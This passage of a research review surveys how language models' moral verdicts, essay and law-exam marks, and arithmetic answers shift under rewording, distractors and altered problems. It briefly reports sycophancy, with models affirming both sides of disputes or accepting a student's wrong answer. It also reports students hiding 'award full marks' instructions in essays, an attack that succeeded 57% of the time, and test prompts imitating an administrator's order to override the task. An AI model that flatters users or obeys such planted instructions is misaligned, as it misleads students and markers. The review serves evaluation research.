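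When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models produced tidy and similar rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked those two as worst and least bad. For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The researchers call the averaged ranking an illusion, which is a little too strong, because averaging over the two orders of the options is a sensible way to cancel a preference for the first one. But an average over different stories is a poor guide to how the model will judge any particular pair.

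### Siding with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to side with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear, is easy to confuse with sensitivity to wording because both can change a verdict without any change in the facts. But sycophancy should push verdicts toward the user's opinion, while a preference for "no" or for the first option doesn't depend on that opinion. Huang's questions expressed no opinion from the user, so sycophancy can't explain those biases. It doesn't easily explain the negation results either. Elkins and Chun point out that a model that simply went along with the user would have agreed that the repairman should not rob the store.

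A direct test of sycophancy is to give a model each side's account of the same dispute, because a sycophantic model will support whoever is speaking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the Reddit disputes tested.

The study's results on sycophancy are mixed. Models became harsher toward narrators who defended themselves, which is the opposite of flattery. But they blamed narrators much less often without instructions to give a verdict. This could be sycophancy, or the models may have offered support because nobody had asked them to judge.

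### What unstable verdicts mean

Researchers disagree about whether an unstable verdict shows that a model has no settled view. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model they tested lacks moral reasoning in driverless-car dilemmas, and the fact that it almost always picks option (B) supports that conclusion. Huang's results suggest that newer models do have settled leanings, since their ratings and free-text decisions would otherwise be unlikely to agree so closely.

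Another explanation is that models respond reasonably to how someone tells a story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-justification as a reason for doubt. People may well do the same. A narrator who admits to having reacted this way before also adds a relevant fact, so a harsher verdict may be right. But this can't explain why moving identical instructions to another part of the prompt changed more than a fifth of verdicts.

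A model's verdicts may also vary because the case is close. In the Reddit study, disputes on which a model gave varying verdicts to the same prompt were more likely to flip after an edit, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. Huang likewise found the largest yes-no biases where a model rated the two courses of action as about equally acceptable.

Close cases are only part of the explanation. A model that was evenly divided should also vary when the same prompt is repeated. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three repeats for 96% of disputes, but its verdict was the same across the three prompts with instructions in only 59% of cases. The second figure comes from a harder sample, which explains some of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that the model often consistently gives one verdict under one prompt and a different one under another. An even division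 also can't explain why a model would favor "no" across many dilemmas.

Comparing models with people would help decide which changes a model should respond to. If one group of people judged the original dispute and another judged the altered version, a tester could compare the difference between the groups' verdicts with the model's shift. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had people check the rewritten posts but not judge the disputes. Even a close match would not prove the model was right to change its verdict, because people have omission bias too, and a model could have learned it from them.

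## Marking student work and answering students

Recent models usually give an essay nearly the same mark if they mark it twice, but that mark can be far from a human marker's. Agreement with human markers depends on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Models also tend to bunch their marks in the middle of the scale, so weak students get marks that are too high and strong students get marks that are too low.

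### Comparing a model's marks with a person's

A teacher who uses a chatbot to mark an essay sends it the essay, the question, a scale such as 0 to 10, and instructions, often with a rubric. The chatbot returns a mark, usually with reasons. Researchers then compare its marks with those of human markers. In this invented example, four programs mark five essays out of 10.

| Essay | Human | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D |
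|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Average error | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Correlation | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | none |
| Weighted kappa | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Most marking studies report quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

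weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same essay) / (average squared difference over all possible pairings)

Program A is off by one mark on four of the five essays, so its average squared difference is 0.8. Pairing each of the five human marks with each of A's five marks gives an average squared difference of 4. A's kappa is therefore 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

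Program B has the same average error as A but a lower kappa, because squaring makes one two-mark error count as much as four one-mark errors. Program C always marks one point too low. Its correlation is perfect, since it ranks the essays correctly, but the one-point gap lowers its kappa. Program D gives every essay 7, so its marks are consistent but useless, though its average error of 1.2 marks might look respectable on its own.

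Kappa also depends on how spread out the marks are. In a class where most students do about equally well, even randomly paired marks differ little, so the same marking errors give a lower kappa.

### Padding, spelling and style

Features such as padding, or spelling where the rubric ignores it, should not affect a mark. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested such features on a system that scores short answers from 1 to 5 for skills such as collaboration. One question is how two friends leading a group project could have planned it better with their group. Spelling and style don't count towards the score. The researchers altered 545 answers whose original scores averaged 3.11.

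| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 |
| Add a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Alter about 30% of characters at random | 2.98 |
| Alter about 40% of characters at random | 2.24 |
| Rewrite at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
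| Rewrite at a first-year college reading level | 3.22 |
| Swap in an answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Swap in an answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding, spelling and style had little effect on the system's scores. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without raising the average score. Repeating the answer lowered the average, whereas in an older scoring system that Walsh and Ivan cite, repetition had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. The stock phrase raised scores slightly and narrowed their spread, which suggests that weak answers gained the most.

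Off-topic answers lost marks, but those about the right skill still earned many marks, and only 13% received the lowest score. Walsh and Ivan report averages but not how many individual scores changed.

The results are only weak evidence about a general chatbot. In this system, GPT-5 models identify relevant features in the answer, and a separate statistical formula converts them into a score. The developers fitted the formula using a collection of 26,571 human-scored answers. A chatbot has to weigh the features without such a formula. If it uses the same models, it can probably also read misspelled text, but style may affect its scores. The evidence is also limited because the answers averaged only 54 words and both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

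Students could also try to manipulate an AI marker by hiding an instruction such as "award full marks" in an essay. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models mark written legal answers, cites a test in which 57% of such attacks on rubric-based markers succeeded.

### Undergraduate and master's essays

In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had five models mark 67 Italian essays from a master's course in psychology. Each essay proposed a project to improve well-being. Each model marked every essay three times, giving a mark out of 30 each time. The models' agreement with the human marks was no better than chance (weighted kappa between −0.04 and 0.02).

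DeepSeek's model seemed the most accurate, with an average error of 1.7 marks. But when the researchers averaged its three marks for each essay, at least half of the essays came out at exactly 27, so it behaved much like Program D. Giving every essay the human average of 26.3 would have produced a root-mean-square error of about 2.2 marks, which is smaller than that of any of the five models. (This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count more.)

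The models' average marks barely changed between runs, but their rankings of the essays did. No model scored above 0.42 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement between its three rankings, and three unrelated rankings without ties would score 0.33 on average. The marks looked stable mainly because they were all close together.

The human marks were also close together, with the middle half between 25 and 28. Two people marked the essays, but nobody recorded who gave which mark, so the researchers could not calculate how closely the two agreed. If they often disagreed, no model could have matched their marks closely.

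A larger study with newer models found better but uneven agreement. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, used 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate one for each of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash), and tested the models on the rest. The ranges below cover all three models, and errors are in points out of 100.

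| University | Weighted kappa | Highest kappa | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.48–0.61 | GPT-5.4 | 5.0–6.3 |
| Nottingham | 0.35–0.41 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.1–5.9 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.28–0.33 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.3–8.6 |

Of the models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, so a trial at one university is a poor guide to which model another should choose. Average errors were similar at Cambridge and Nottingham, but kappa was lower at Nottingham, where the human marks were less spread out.

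Changing the prompt affected Gemini most. Its root-mean-square error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points across the 27 prompts, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Including the university's full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points and did not help the other two models.

The models bunched their marks together: the standard deviation of their marks was only 46–83% of that of the human marks. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The average of the three models was about 12 points too low for first-class work (70 or above) and 12 points too high for work below 50. Some of this would happen even without bunching, because a program whose marks were as spread out as the human ones, but had a correlation of 0.4 with them, would turn a 10-point gap into 4 points on average. An explicit instruction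 to avoid bunching made Claude less accurate and helped none of the models.

Averaging the three models' marks was not reliably better than using the best model's. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias, so a second model is a poor check on the first. The 63% figure probably overstates the shared bias, because each assignment had only one human mark. If that mark was too high, three accurate models would all appear to have marked too low.

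**Style.** Measures of vocabulary, length, sentence complexity and similar features, together with the university, explained 32–37% of the variation in each model's marks but 11% in the human marks. Essays with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models but not from people. The sentences may not have caused the higher marks, because students who write complex sentences may also argue better in ways that one human marker missed. To check this, a tester would have to rewrite the same essay in simpler sentences, as Walsh and Ivan did with short answers.

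### What rubrics and marked examples add

A longer rubric doesn't always help. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on essays by American school students and learners of English. For one overall mark, the full rubric raised the kappa of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.53 to 0.60 compared with a prompt of a few sentences. When the model gave separate marks for six traits, such as cohesion and grammar, the full rubric lowered its average kappa from 0.32 to 0.24. The researchers suggest that many detailed instructions at once interfere with each other.

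Some of the gain on overall marks may have come from the format of the marks. The prompt specified whole marks from 1 to 6. If the model had given only whole marks, every wrong mark would have been off by at least one point, and an average error of 0.73 would have required at least 27% of marks to be exactly right. The published figure for the short prompt is 17%, so the model must often have given fractions.

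The same model marked learners' grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale. This bias was consistent enough to detect with five to ten human-marked essays. The prompt didn't mention that the writers were learning English, and human markers may have taken this into account.

Adding marked examples to a rubric can improve a model's marking. In *Specialists or Generalists?*, Idowu and Almasoud (2026) had GPT-5.1 mark 450 of the American school essays from 1 to 6 using the official rubric. Adding 12 marked examples, two for each possible mark, raised kappa from 0.57 to 0.72. Exact matches rose only from 49% to 54%, so the examples must have helped largely by making big errors rarer. The model still gave the right mark to only 8 of the 26 essays that people had marked 5, and it often marked strong essays too low. Corsi and colleagues used no marked examples, so their results may understate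 how well a model could mark if a university gave it some of its own.

Rubrics seem most useful when they are written for a particular question. In a German study that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 marked law exams with and without a sample solution and a marking scheme for the case. Adding both raised its kappa from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. However, the public law figures come from only 16 scripts, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less. The rubrics in the British study didn't help, perhaps because they were a university's general criteria, which describe good work in any assignment and don't list the points a particular answer should contain, as a marking scheme does.

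### Law exams and disagreement among examiners

Human examiners are an unreliable standard for marking written law exams. In another study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 German practice exams on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.5 points apart on average, though with so many markers the extremes would be some way apart even if most markers agreed. When 17 American law professors marked the same essays in 1968, the reliability of one professor's marks was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. A model that perfectly matched one professor's marks would therefore reproduce that professor's quirks.

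In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers, each out of 10, using the same official rules and reference answers. Three leading models agreed with each other more than the examiners did. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, was 0.77 for those models and 0.36 for the examiners.

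Most of that gap came from three answers to one question about company law. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the legal exception that justified it, and the marking rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

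On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave an average mark of 5 or more. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with marks of 1, 0.5 and 5.5. The researchers conclude that models reproduce the majority's reading of the rules and miss a legitimate minority reading. Three answers and one dissenting examiner are a small basis for this conclusion, but the case shows that high agreement among models can hide disagreement among examiners, since a candidate who got 6 from every model would not learn that a qualified examiner might have given 1.

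A model could also agree with the others without making fine distinctions between answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, in effect marking it as a fail or a pass.

A Polish study found a much larger gap between a model's marks and those of human examiners. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write a judgment for the exam that selects members of Poland's public procurement appeals board. The official committee and GPT-4o each marked the judgments out of 100. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

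| Writer of the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o | Committee, use of legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee found misapplied provisions and citations of articles that don't exist, yet GPT-4o gave all three judgments nearly full marks for their use of the law. Its marks for the best and worst judgments also barely differed. GPT-4o's marks were much closer to the committee's on language, for which even the committee gave two of the judgments 7 out of 10.

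Three scripts are too few to show how often this happens, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The account of the committee's reasons is also contradictory. According to it, Claude named one judge when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 named several when the case needed one. But ordinary disagreement among examiners is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points, all in the same direction.

Repeating the marking would probably not have revealed the problem. When Corsi and colleagues had models mark 165 assignments five times each, the degree class stayed the same for 87–99% of them, depending on the model. Human examiners vary more, but some of their errors are specific to one examiner, so a second examiner can correct them. If models share a bias, adding more models makes the mark look more certain without making it more accurate.

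According to Nagl, models that mark legal answers also need to be tested on two rules that German examiners must follow, and nobody has yet done this. Examiners must not mark a different but defensible route to a solution as wrong, and they must not penalize an early mistake twice when the student reasons correctly from it. A tester could write versions of an answer that take such a route or contain such a mistake, and check whether a model's marks follow these rules.

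### Answering students

A chatbot tutor should sometimes word its reply differently even when the correct answer is the same. Suppose a student asks how to add 1/2 and 1/3. The answer is 5/6 whether the question contains typos or is written in a beginner's English, but a student still learning English may need shorter sentences and simpler words. A tester should therefore compare the answer and the steps of the explanation, not the wording.

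If the student adds "I think it's 2/5", the reply should also explain why adding the tops and bottoms separately doesn't work. A chatbot that repeats its standard explanation gives the right answer but doesn't correct the mistake, and one that accepts 2/5 is being sycophantic. The test also needs students who suggest something correct, such as converting both fractions to twelfths, because otherwise a chatbot could get a perfect score by rejecting every suggestion.

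Liu and colleagues' experiment with simulated learners' English is only partly relevant here, because the researchers scored the answers, not the quality of any explanation. Nagl reports that individual feedback raises law students' grades, but that nobody has tested whether feedback from a model improves learning in law.

Students already ask chatbots to estimate the quality of their essays, so weaknesses in marking also matter when models answer students. When the British universities gave work a mark below 50, the models' marks were about 12 points higher on average. A chatbot could therefore tell a student whose draft deserves 45 to expect a mark in the high 50s, and the student might see little reason to revise it.

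## Reasoning problems with changed numbers, names and distracting facts

Strong models solve school arithmetic problems almost as well when the names and numbers are changed. In 2024, adding irrelevant facts hurt performance far more than these changes did, but it seems to hurt newer models less. Models still struggle with problems that have no answer, and researchers can find altered olympiad problems that even frontier models often get wrong.

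### One problem, many versions

A template turns one arithmetic problem into many. For example, "A library buys 12 boxes of 8 books. How many books is that?" can become "BUYER buys B boxes of N ITEMS. How many ITEMS is that?", with the answer B × N. Ten buyers, ten kinds of item and 20 choices for each number give 40,000 problems, and a program can mark them all. The tester can also add a sentence to the template.

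| Version | Change to the library problem | Correct answer | Wrong answer to look for | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | A school buys 12 boxes of 8 lamps | 96 | Anything else | Reliance on memorized text |
| New numbers | 17 boxes of 23 books | 391 | 96 | A memorized answer |
| New numbers | 17 boxes of 23 books | 391 | 381 | Weak calculation |
| Irrelevant fact | "5 have torn covers" | 96 | 91 | A distracted reading |
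| New condition | "It returns 5. How many does it keep?" | 91 | 96 | A missed condition |

One wrong answer is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because the model might also have failed the original problem on another run. The model's written working helps distinguish between them. For example, if a problem requires multiplying 17 by 23 and the model writes "17 × 23 = 381" instead of 391, it set the problem up correctly but made an arithmetic error.

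### GSM-Symbolic and the smaller kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, ran the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates, generated 50 variants of each and tested 25 models. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the templates, which asks how long a cook needs to prepare some shrimps. For example, if the cook peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. The template allows only totals that divide evenly by both rates, so the answer is a whole number.

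In a second set of variants, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause as well |
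|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, is Phi-3-mini's drop in percentage points and includes the effect of the new names and numbers. The distracting clause alone accounts for a drop of about 63 points for Phi-3-mini and 32 for GPT-4o, which the new numbers had hardly affected.

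Some of the other published figures look like copying errors. The base and chatbot versions of Llama 3 8B scored 61% and 74% on the original questions, yet their results on the variants, including the spread, are identical to the last decimal. The results for two versions of Gemma 7B have the same problem.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically. Their best evidence is that the distracting clause still misled several models after they had seen eight solved versions of the same question without it. They also write that new names would not confuse a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they report no tests of schoolchildren.

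### Objections to the 2024 conclusion

A score of 85% on only 100 original questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and generating more variants of those questions can't remove that uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact and tested whether scores on the 50 sets of variants differed from it. They concede that their results would not be statistically significant under a rival set of assumptions, which they reject.

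Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between questions. Only eight models' performance changed significantly, even before correcting for the number of models tested. The other 12 may also have been affected, since a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of three or four points. Nearly all the models in the 2024 study did worse on the variants, but they were all tested on the same 100 questions, so their results aren't independent evidence.

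The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Długosz and colleagues confirmed this with a statistical test comparing the whole numbers in the two sets. To test whether larger numbers lowered accuracy, they scored each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The library problem scores log 12 + log 8 = 1.98, and the version with 17 boxes of 23 scores 2.59. After they adjusted for this score, the drop in accuracy was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight remaining models. When the models wrote short programs to do the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer lowered accuracy.

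Different models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's performance drop disappeared when it wrote programs, which suggests weak arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when it first listed the given quantities under a heading, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Only two models showed a pattern best explained by memorized solutions. These explanations depend on whether results were statistically significant, and Długosz and colleagues present them as hypotheses.

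Their reanalysis left out the irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't explain the largest drops. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the cause of these drops inside Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote their own irrelevant clauses because the 2024 set was never released. The model processes text in 80 successive layers. Qu and Gomes copied its internal state from one problem into its run on another to see at which layer this changed the answer. They found four stages, in which the model drops the details of the story, chooses the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates.

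The irrelevant clause disrupts the second stage. In the library problem, the model would plan 12 × 8 − 5 instead of 12 × 8 and then carry out the wrong plan correctly. Strengthening a small group of components that counteract the wrong plan fixed about half of the failures. This evidence is detailed but comes mainly from one model. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model merely retrieves similar solutions, since the failures could come from a weak step in a method that usually works.

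### Leaked questions

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its questions and answers have probably entered the training data of many models. Suppose a model can work out 80% of such questions and has also memorized the answers to 30 of 100 original questions. It gets those 30 right plus 80% of the other 70, for a score of 86%. On variants with new numbers, it scores 80%. The six-point drop occurs because memorization raised the original score, not because the new numbers confused the model.

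The drop in accuracy on changed problems can also understate the effect of test problems leaking into the training data. A model that has memorized a solution's steps, not just the final number, can reuse them on every variant from the same template, so newly written problems are a better check.

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) found what they consider strong signs of leakage in CRUXEval, a public test in which models predict the output of short programs. Accuracy fell after they made changes meant to leave the difficulty almost the same. But one change replaced a piece of text in the program with random characters, which may make the problem harder even for a model that has never seen the test, because language models process familiar words more easily than random strings.

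### Three levels of change

Writing templates by hand is slow, so Xu and colleagues automated it. A language model translates a question into a short program, the software alters the program, and GPT-4o describes the alteration in English. Running the altered program gives the new answer. Applied to the library problem, their three levels would look like this:

1. **Observe.** The model answers the original question (96).
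2. **Mutate.** The numbers change (17 × 23 = 391), or somebody adds a useless fact.
3. **Imagine.** A sentence at the end revises something stated earlier, such as "Suppose each box holds 10 books instead of 8" (120).

Most of the models scored around 95% on the original GSM8K questions. Nearly all lost about 10 points when the numbers changed. Adding irrelevant facts lowered scores less, especially for large models. Scores fell most at the third level. The models included GPT-4o and o1-preview, so the results cover the same generation of models as the 2024 study.

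Manual checks found an unclear question or a wrong answer in about 3% of the variants with new numbers and 5–7% of those at the third level. These faults could explain roughly a third of the 10-point drop, and larger numbers might explain some of the rest.

Xu and colleagues argue that extra difficulty can't account for the third-level results, because models did worse on third-level questions that needed three operations than on original questions that needed seven. But the number of operations doesn't fully measure difficulty. In a third-level question, a solver also has to notice that the last sentence overrides an earlier one and decide which of the later quantities change, which people would probably find harder too.

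Random variants of the same template differ in difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the variants most likely to make a given model fail. They compared the model's internal state on each variant with its state on variants it had solved, and treated a large distance as a sign of difficulty. The search filled in the template one slot at a time, keeping the choices with the largest distances. For Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM-Symbolic templates, when a wrongly answered variant was paired with a correctly answered one, the wrongly answered variant had the larger distance 80% of the time.

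The resulting drops were up to five times as large as those from random variants. Mondorf and colleagues say that random sampling overstates robustness. That is true when the goal is to find out how badly a model can fail, as in designing a safety check. But a student with an ordinary homework problem will rarely meet the worst of 40,000 versions, so the random sample is a better guide to that student's experience.

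**Implausible names.** Changing only the nouns in a logic problem can affect a model's performance when the new nouns make a statement absurd, as when "all cats are mammals" becomes "all kettles are mammals". Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, gave five small open models 81 such problems. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 86% to 48% when it answered directly. When the models worked step by step, the scores of three changed by less than three points, but Llama's still fell by 20.

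They also had the models translate each problem into formal logic for a separate program to solve. No model's accuracy then differed by more than five points between the ordinary and absurd problems. But accuracy on the ordinary problems was much lower than with step-by-step working, and it was no better on the absurd ones. Gemma 3 12B scored 69% on the ordinary problems and 67% on the absurd ones, compared with 93% and 90% with step-by-step working.

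### Retests on newer models

The most direct retest is *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026), which applied seven families of changes to the same 100 questions at five levels of severity. Software and model judges rejected about a fifth of the 5,673 candidate problems. The table gives accuracy for the six families that should not alter the answer, with more weight on heavily changed problems.

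| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Typos and noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Layout | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Extra background | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Golsefid also records a collapse point, the first level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own starting score. For GPT-4o mini, that threshold is about 71%, and irrelevant sentences reduced its accuracy below this even at the lowest level. The two strongest models collapsed in only one of these six families, conflicting instructions, and only at the highest level. At that level, the added text imitated an administrator's order to override the task. Obeying isn't always clearly a mistake, since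 a user may change their mind halfway through a message.

Adding irrelevant sentences lowered o4-mini's score by one point and did not lower Gemini's. These distractions were probably milder than those in GSM-Symbolic, so the results may overstate the improvement since 2024. GPT-4o mini, which was tested in both studies, lost 38 points with the added clause in GSM-Symbolic and 21 with Golsefid's sentences. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote clauses that could be mistaken for a reason to subtract or apply a discount, whereas Golsefid required only that the sentences be plausible and irrelevant. The newer models might lose more points on problems like the kiwi one.

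GPT-5 also performed fairly well on logic problems with distractors. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), its score fell from 92.9% to 89.8% as the researchers added distractors. When they sent the same prompt twice, 97.0% of its answers matched, so some of the fall may be chance.

Results in Bengali are much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when two irrelevant facts were added to problems in *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set for grades 6 to 8. Reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points in *DAGGER* (2026), another Bengali test. The most damaging distractions in *DAGGER* were quantities belonging to somebody else, as if the library problem mentioned that a nearby school had bought 6 boxes. The type of distraction may therefore explain part of the gap between Bengali and English. To measure the effect of language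 alone, a tester would have to give models the same distracting problems in both languages.

### Problems with no answer

Removing a premise can make a problem unsolvable. "A library buys 12 boxes of books. How many books is that?" has no answer, and a good reply is to ask how many books are in each box. Adding an impossible premise has a similar effect. If the library buys 12 boxes of 8 books and returns 100 of them, subtraction gives −4, but the library can't return more books than it bought.

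Golsefid's seventh family contains five types of unanswerable question. The scores show how well the four models recognized each type.

| Why the question has no answer | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 92–95% |
| Invented evidence | 78–90% |
| A value nobody can know yet | 36–74% |
| An invented person or thing | 33–67% |
| An impossible premise | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

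Models nearly always detected a missing number, perhaps because they can't calculate without one. A problem with an impossible premise still contains every number they need. Phi-4-mini was the weakest at arithmetic but the best at detecting impossible premises, so this skill doesn't simply come with mathematical ability.

The exact percentages are doubtful. The prompt told the models to return a final number in a fixed format, which discourages them from saying that a question has no answer. GPT-4o mini graded the replies, including its own, with partial credit for signs of uncertainty, and nobody compared its grades with a person's. The study's overall accuracy curve drops steeply at level 5, where o4-mini scores 65%, down from 98% on unchanged questions. Golsefid attributes this drop to the impossible premises, the fifth type of unanswerable question, which are a different kind of task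 from the other four rather than a more severe version of them.

A test of this skill also needs solvable problems, including some with odd but possible premises, so that a model can't do well by calling everything unsolvable.

### Altered olympiad problems and the 2026 record

AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their AI systems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress was even faster on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. GPT-5, the best model in September 2025, scored 24.8%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). A year later models had reached 94%, Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

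Yet frontier models can fail altered versions of olympiad problems whose original versions they usually solve. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describe a competition to predict such failures from a model's internal workings. They wrote templates for problems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems, and published examples of these failures.

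| Model | Change | Success rate on one problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrased | 100% → 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typos | 60% → 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edit that keeps the answer | 70% → 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Irrelevant information | 60% → 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Made unsolvable | 100% → 10% |

Each row describes one problem that the organizers picked as an example, so the table doesn't show average performance. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten attempts at each version. If so, a model whose true success rate stayed at 45% would still show a fall of 30 points or more about 13% of the time by chance. Qwen3.5's losses from four edits to the same problem are all measured from its 60% score on the original, so one lucky set of attempts at the original would have inflated all four. The fall from 100% to 10% is far too large to be due to chance.

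Olympiad templates are also difficult to get right. In one, the task is to find a length in a triangle as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n as the answer. The original triangle has sides of 108, 126 and 39, so the fraction is 702/49 and the answer is 751. The template's rules also allow sides of 101, 127 and 38, for which the fraction is 1,356,733/174,723. The published program considers only denominators below 1,000, so it would mark the correct answer wrong. Even with a correct answer key, this variant requires far more laborious arithmetic than the original. GPT-5.2's loss in the table comes from rephrasing this problem, not from changing the side lengths.

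Language models can solve hard problems yet fail altered versions of easier ones for several reasons. A benchmark score is an average, while the published failures are selected. A model that solves 99% of a template's 40,000 variants still fails 400 of them, and a determined researcher will find some. The record scores also come from different systems than the ones in robustness tests, often with more time to work.

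Another reason is the way people write contest problems. Olympiad committees remove unnecessary facts and make sure that a solution exists. A model trained on such problems may learn to use every number and to answer every question. Those habits help it in a contest, but they would lead it to subtract the smaller kiwis or calculate how many books remain after an impossible return. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues made a similar suggestion about training data, which could be true even if the model can reason.

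Leakage is a poor explanation for the olympiad scores, because the committee chooses new problems every year. The altered problems show that a system that solves one version of a problem may fail on another. To measure how often the best systems do this, a tester would have to give them randomly chosen variants of new problems, allow several attempts at each version, and have a mathematician check the answers.

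## Making answers steadier

A developer whose model gives different answers to reworded versions of the same question can try several remedies. These range from changing only the prompt, which takes the least work, to retraining the model, which takes the most. Most make answers more consistent, but not always more accurate.

### Fixing the prompt and cleaning the input

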